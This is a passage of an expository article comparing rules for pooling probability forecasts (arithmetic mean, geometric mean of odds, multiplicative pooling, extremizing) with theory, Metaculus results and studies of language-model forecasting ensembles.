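Both means always lie between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the right answer can fall outside that range if the forecasters know different things. In an example of Mennen's, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence divides the odds by 3, so together their evidence divides the odds by 9, and the right answer is 10%. If they had started at 10% and risen to 25%, each expert's evidence would have tripled the odds, and the right answer would be 50%. The geometric mean of odds and the arithmetic mean are both 25% in each case.

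Generalizing from cases like this, Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when everyone has the same information and differs only in how they interpret it. In that case, if all members agree, the group has no reason to give a different probability, and external Bayesianity makes sense because new evidence reaches everyone. When each member has private information beyond some common background, they favour multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the members' probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms.

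Their argument replaces external Bayesianity with another condition: it should make no difference whether one member learns something before the group pools its opinions or the whole group learns it afterwards. For a yes/no question, the formula follows quickly. Start with everyone at odds of 1 and call the group's odds c. Moving the first member to odds of o₁ is like giving that member evidence with a likelihood ratio of o₁, so the group's odds must become c × o₁. Doing the same for the other members gives

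pooled odds = c × o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ

If nobody has private evidence, everyone is still at the shared prior odds q. The group should then be at q too, which requires c = 1/qⁿ⁻¹. With two experts at odds of 1/3, the formula gives odds of 1/9 (Mennen's 10%) if they started at odds of 1, and odds of 1 (Mennen's 50%) if they started at 1/9.

Razo and Cohen (2026) warn in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* that multiplying two people's updated probabilities generally counts their shared prior twice. In the second version of Mennen's example, multiplying without correcting for the prior would give 10% instead of 50%.

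Most real groups fall between these extremes, and Dietrich proved that no rule handles both kinds of evidence correctly in general. Suppose the two experts each moved from 50% to 25%, and half of each expert's evidence, measured in log odds, was common to both. The right answer is then 16%, between the 25% for fully shared evidence and the 10% for fully private evidence. Extremizing is an attempt to make this kind of correction without knowing exactly which evidence the experts shared.

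Even the multiplicative rule works only if the private evidence is independent. Ord showed how wrong a pooled forecast can otherwise be with a game in which A, B and C each get one of three cards, a Jack, a Queen and a King, and the King wins. A and B look at their own cards and each say that C has a 50% chance of winning. Neither would say this while holding the King, so C must have it, and the right answer is 100%. Both means give 50%. Multiplicative pooling, starting from C's initial chance of 1/3, gives only 67%, because it doesn't account for the fact that if neither A nor B has the King, C must have it.

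Sevilla thought this kind of dependence was unusual, and later pointed to a condition of Neyman's that excludes it. Under that condition, each additional forecast adds less information than the one before. The card game violates it because learning A's forecast raises C's chance from 33% to 50%, and learning B's then raises it to 100%.

### When geometric pooling recovers private evidence

Geometric pooling can solve the card game if A and B report probabilities for complete deals. Say A has the Jack and B has the Queen. A gives a 50% chance to each of the two deals in which A has the Jack, and B does the same for the two deals in which B has the Queen. Only the deal in which C has the King gets a positive probability from both. The geometric pool therefore gives that deal 100%, while the linear pool still gives C only a 50% chance of having the King.

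*Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the geometric pool always gives exactly what one person with all the evidence would believe. The members must start from the same prior, each must learn for certain that some possibilities are false, and they must report their probabilities for every remaining possibility. Each member has then divided the prior probability of every possibility they haven't ruled out by a constant, so the pool preserves the prior ratios between the possibilities that nobody has ruled out. Any possibility that someone has ruled out gets zero. This holds for any non-zero weights that sum to 1, whereas the linear pool gives the right result only if everyone has learned the same thing.

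Geometric pooling works here because one forecaster's probability of zero makes the pooled probability zero, a property its critics usually treat as a defect. This depends on the zeros being correct, and Ord doubted the accuracy of experts who report tiny probabilities.

Pettigrew and Weisberg think the result gives geometric pooling only limited support. Harmonic pooling, which uses a different kind of average, passes the same test. Also, anyone who reports a probability for every possibility has already revealed their evidence through which possibilities they assign zero, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence itself.

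They also examine a more realistic case, in which two people watch different tosses of the same coin and report how likely they think each possible bias is. If they start with the same prior, and one sees 70 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 30 in 100, the geometric pool is what someone with that prior would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100. The combined evidence is 100 heads in 200, so the pool reflects the right proportion of heads but understates the strength of the evidence by half.

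If the two people report only their probabilities that the next toss will land heads, the arithmetic mean can be the better rule. Suppose they start out thinking every bias equally likely, and one sees 90 heads in 100 tosses while the other sees 50 heads in another 100. Their forecasts for the next toss are 89.2% and 50%. Someone who had seen all 200 tosses would forecast 69.8%. The arithmetic mean is 69.6%, the geometric mean of odds is 74.2%, and multiplicative pooling gives 89.2%. Each person's evidence is private, but it is about the coin's bias, and the next toss remains uncertain even after enough tosses to estimate the bias accurately.

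## Does averaging log odds give more accurate forecasts?

Averaging log odds has usually made pooled forecasts from people slightly more accurate. The 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, Sevilla's main evidence, pooled the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score of the simple rules. Some more complex rules did better, and the geometric mean of odds with extremizing did best.

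In 1978, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two means performed about equally well. But the individual probabilities ranged only from 5% to 95%, where the two means tend to be close, so the experiment was unlikely to show a large difference.

### The test on Metaculus questions

A larger test appeared in the comments under Sevilla's post. A reader, Simon M., took 847 yes/no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were known and pooled the forecasts on each in several ways. Half the questions had more than 78 forecasters. Simon M. tried each rule with equal weights and with Metaculus's own weights, which favour recent forecasts. Lower scores are better:

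| Rule | Brier, recency weights | Brier, equal weights | Log, recency weights | Log, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 | 0.380 | 0.417 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The geometric mean of odds scored best of the three every time, but adding recency weights helped more than changing the pooling rule. Switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds improved the Brier score by 0.006 to 0.008, while adding recency weights improved it by 0.013 to 0.016. The arithmetic mean with recency weights beat the geometric mean of odds without them.

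One rule, the geometric mean of the probabilities without rescaling, did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds, scoring 0.114 with recency weights. Unless all the forecasters agree, it gives "yes" a lower probability than the rescaled version does. Simon M. included it because Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance that the event in a question would happen. Its success therefore reflects that bias, and the rule would do worse if someone reworded the questions so that "yes" meant "no".

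The test provides little evidence about very extreme forecasts, which were central to Sevilla's argument. Simon M.'s script used forecasts in whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so it couldn't distinguish an insider who says 1 in 1,000 from one who says 1 in 10,000.

The ranking was the same for both scores, although in theory each score has its own matching rule. Neyman illustrated the theory with forecasts of 10% and 50%. Picking one of the two at random gives an expected Brier score of 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. The arithmetic mean, 30%, improves on this by 0.04 either way, the largest improvement any forecast can guarantee. For the log score, the geometric mean of odds, 25%, gives the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.11 either way. These guarantees are relative to a random choice between the experts, so a rule with the weaker guarantee can still score better on real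 questions. Neyman did not advise choosing a pooling rule by the score, and thought Simon M.'s data showed fairly convincingly that averaging log odds works better under both scores.

### Is it only because the forecasts are more extreme?

Mennen had a simpler explanation for such results. Averaging log odds tends to give more extreme forecasts than averaging probabilities, and the forecasters in these studies were underconfident. Any method that moved the pooled forecasts away from 50% would then have improved the scores. Mennen wrote that averaging log odds always gives the more extreme forecast, but this is only guaranteed if all the forecasts are on the same side of 50%. For forecasts of 99%, 10% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 39.7% and the geometric mean of odds gives 51.7%, which is closer to 50%.

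Extremizing, which multiplies the pooled log odds by a factor d, offers a test of this explanation. A factor of 1.73, for example, turns 70% into 81% and 25% into 13%. If Mennen is right, the advantage of averaging log odds should mostly disappear once each rule uses its best factor.

Sevilla later published the necessary figures for 899 Metaculus questions, using recency weights. The best factors were about 1.55 for the geometric mean of odds and 1.60 for the arithmetic mean:

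| Rule | Brier, plain | Brier, extremized | Log, plain | Log, extremized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.392 | 0.355 |

Extremizing reduces the gap from 0.006 to 0.001 on the Brier score and from 0.022 to 0.005 on the log score. The extremized arithmetic mean also beats the plain geometric mean of odds. So Mennen's explanation accounts for most of the advantage on Metaculus, though perhaps not all, since averaging log odds still does slightly better on the log score, which is more sensitive to forecasts near 0% and 100%.

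### How much to extremize

The two main reasons to extremize are that individual forecasters may be too cautious and that they may each have private evidence, which an average understates. Neither reason determines what the factor should be. Satopää and colleagues fitted their factor to their own questions, which was why Sevilla had been wary of it.

Simon M. had the same worry about extremizing on Metaculus, because some factor will improve past forecasts in hindsight unless they were perfectly calibrated. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% underconfident afterwards, so a factor that suited the old questions could be too large for new ones. Too large a factor can also worsen scores. When Simon M. tried a factor of 2.5, the Brier score improved by only 0.001, while the log score worsened from 0.370 to 0.386.

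Sevilla was perhaps 70% confident that an extremizing factor fitted to the last 100 questions would help on the next 100. Simon M. tested that method on past data and offered to bet against it at those odds. Over roughly the last 200 questions, it had done only marginally better than the plain geometric mean of odds. Simon M. also argued that extremizing makes less sense when forecasters can see each other's forecasts, as they can on Metaculus, because they have less private evidence.

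In 2021, Neyman and the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden derived a factor that doesn't have to be fitted to past questions. It increases with the number of forecasters and approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73. Their method moves the average away from a baseline, which stands for what the forecasters believed before they learned anything of their own:

pooled forecast = baseline + d × (average forecast − baseline)

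They derived it from a worst-case analysis. Someone chooses a pooling rule, and an adversary then decides what each expert knows, so as to make the rule perform as badly as possible compared with a person who has all the experts' information. The adversary must ensure that each additional expert adds less information than the one before, a condition that Ord's card game violates. Among rules of this form, theirs has the best worst-case performance.

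Their theorem is about estimates of a quantity, judged by squared error. Sevilla made the further assumption that it could be applied to log odds, and found that it worked well on the 899 questions. The resulting method scored 0.111 with a baseline of 50%, as good as the factor chosen in hindsight, and 0.106 with a baseline of 36%, the best result in Sevilla's comparison. The 36% was the share of these questions that had resolved "yes", which was known only afterwards, although Sevilla found that this share had been fairly stable over time.

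Because of this, Sevilla changed the default recommendation to extremizing the average log odds with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor. Neyman, who read a draft, was more cautious, saying that it wasn't clear what a baseline means for log odds, that the worst-case measure might not be the one that matters, and that the factor should ultimately come from data. A factor designed for the worst case can easily be wrong for a particular group. Neyman also suspected that one should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, because the experts then probably share more of their information.

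### Extremizing and shared evidence

Extremizing from a fixed baseline is not externally Bayesian. The average log odds of the two earlier forecasters, at 10% and 50%, correspond to a probability of 25%. Extremizing from a baseline of 50% with a factor of 1.73 gives 13%. If everyone then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, Bayes' rule raises this to 31%. But if the forecasters update first, their average is 50%, and extremizing leaves it unchanged. In this order, the shared evidence multiplies the pooled odds by 3^1.73, or 6.7, instead of 3.

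The problem disappears if the baseline is updated as well. Shared evidence with a likelihood ratio of r then adds log r to both the average and the baseline, and the pooled log odds change by

d × log r + (1 − d) × log r = log r

In the example, the baseline rises from 50% to 75%. Extremizing the new average of 50% away from the new baseline gives 31%, as it should. The baseline works like an extra forecaster with a weight of 1 − d, or −0.73, so the weights again sum to 1.

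This is hard to do with a baseline like Metaculus's 36%, which doesn't change when there is news about a particular question. Mennen suggested using the pooled forecast of people who are well calibrated but know little about the subject. That forecast would reflect widely known news, so extremizing would mainly amplify what the experts know beyond that.

### Language models without search

Averaging log odds has done worse with some language models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Manifold. Ten were cloud models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and five were small models that ran locally. None could search the web. The main comparison used 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, so that no model could simply remember the answer:

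| Rule | Brier, cloud models | Brier, local models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 0.312 | 0.340 |
| Median | 0.343 | 0.354 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.360 | 0.378 |

All of these scores are worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time. The arithmetic mean of all 15 models was on the right side of 50% for 51% of the questions, about as often as a coin toss would be. A forecaster who can't tell which events will happen gets a worse expected Brier score by being more confident. Answering 70% or 30% at random gives 0.29, and answering 90% or 10% gives 0.41. Overconfidence is therefore the likely reason the ranking reversed. Mennen's explanation also works in this direction, since the more extreme rule loses when the forecasters are already too extreme. Douven did not directly test whether overconfidence was the cause, for example by shrinking both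 means towards 50% before comparing them.

The best rule in the experiment was a logistic regression, a formula with a fitted weight for each model, which scored 0.241. Douven trained it on 160 earlier questions and attributes its success to the models' different patterns of error. The larger weights tended to go to models whose errors were less correlated with those of the others, rather than to the most accurate models. The arithmetic mean of all 15 models scored 0.313, but most of the regression's improvement over it didn't require any information from the models, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. A neural network trained on the same questions scored 0.264, worse than always answering 50%.

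Douven also found a formula that uses only two models and scored 0.243. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference into a forecast with the logistic function. The difference is always between −1 and 1, so the forecast is always between 27% and 73%. Avoiding extreme forecasts may explain much of this formula's success too.

### Language models with search

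Models that can search for news seem to have the opposite problem. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news independently and then each make a forecast. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system answered, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The forecasts with search were too cautious, so the system might give 60% when the true probability was about 85%.

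In Alur and colleagues' tests, extremizing helped, and it mattered much more than which mean they extremized. On a set of questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the arithmetic mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. With Neyman and Roughgarden's extremizing factor of 1.73, the arithmetic mean improved to 0.1076, and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.1085. The best factor in hindsight was 2.27 for their system and 1.72 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Alur and colleagues didn't report the geometric mean of odds without extremizing, so their results don't show whether it beats the plain arithmetic mean.

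Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, compared the plain means using an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which searched the web and answered 400 ForecastBench questions five times each. Averaging the log odds of the five answers gave "a small boost" over averaging the probabilities, but not consistently. Murphy still preferred averaging log odds for this benchmark, partly because it keeps forecasts more extreme when the runs agree and because failed runs, which count as 50%, distort it less. If four runs say 95% and the fifth fails, the arithmetic mean drops to 86%, while the geometric mean of odds drops to 91%.

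Murphy also tried a rule that moves the pooled forecast towards 50% when the runs disagree. When fitted, the rule made no adjustment, so Murphy found no sign of the overconfidence that Douven's results suggest. This is consistent with search being the main difference, but the studies also used different models and questions. Murphy, like Alur and colleagues, pooled repeated runs of one system, while Douven pooled different models.

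### Fitted weights

ForecastBench's creators built their own ensembles from three models with three prompts each. Peng and colleagues say the creators compared the median with two geometric rules but not with the arithmetic mean. Peng and colleagues made that comparison themselves, using forecasts the benchmark had collected from 70 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered the same questions, and tested 1,121 pairs. They compared each pair with the best single model in its group, which was never part of the pair.

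With equal weights, the two means performed similarly. The arithmetic mean matched or beat the best model for 70 pairs, compared with 52 for the geometric mean of odds. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the best model's Brier score more often, for 375 pairs compared with 345.

Fitting the weights on separate training questions made a much larger difference, especially for the linear pool. With fitted weights, the linear pool matched or beat the best model for 315 pairs, compared with 84 for the log-odds pool. In one group, Peng and colleagues compared the two fitted rules on the same 28 pairs, and the linear pool did better on all of them.

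The weights didn't have to sum to 1, so this isn't a clean test of probabilities against log odds. In the linear pool, weights that sum to less than 1 lower every forecast. In one group, for example, the best pair's weights were 0.53 and 0.13, which turn two forecasts of 60% into 40%. The best linear pair's weights summed to less than 1 in 12 of the 16 groups, which would help if the models overestimated the chance of "yes", as Metaculus users did. The log-odds pool can't make this correction because its weights can only move forecasts towards or away from 50%, so two forecasts of 60% always stay above 50%. Adding a constant to the log odds would make the correction possible, much as a baseline other than 50% did for Sevilla's Metaculus forecasts.
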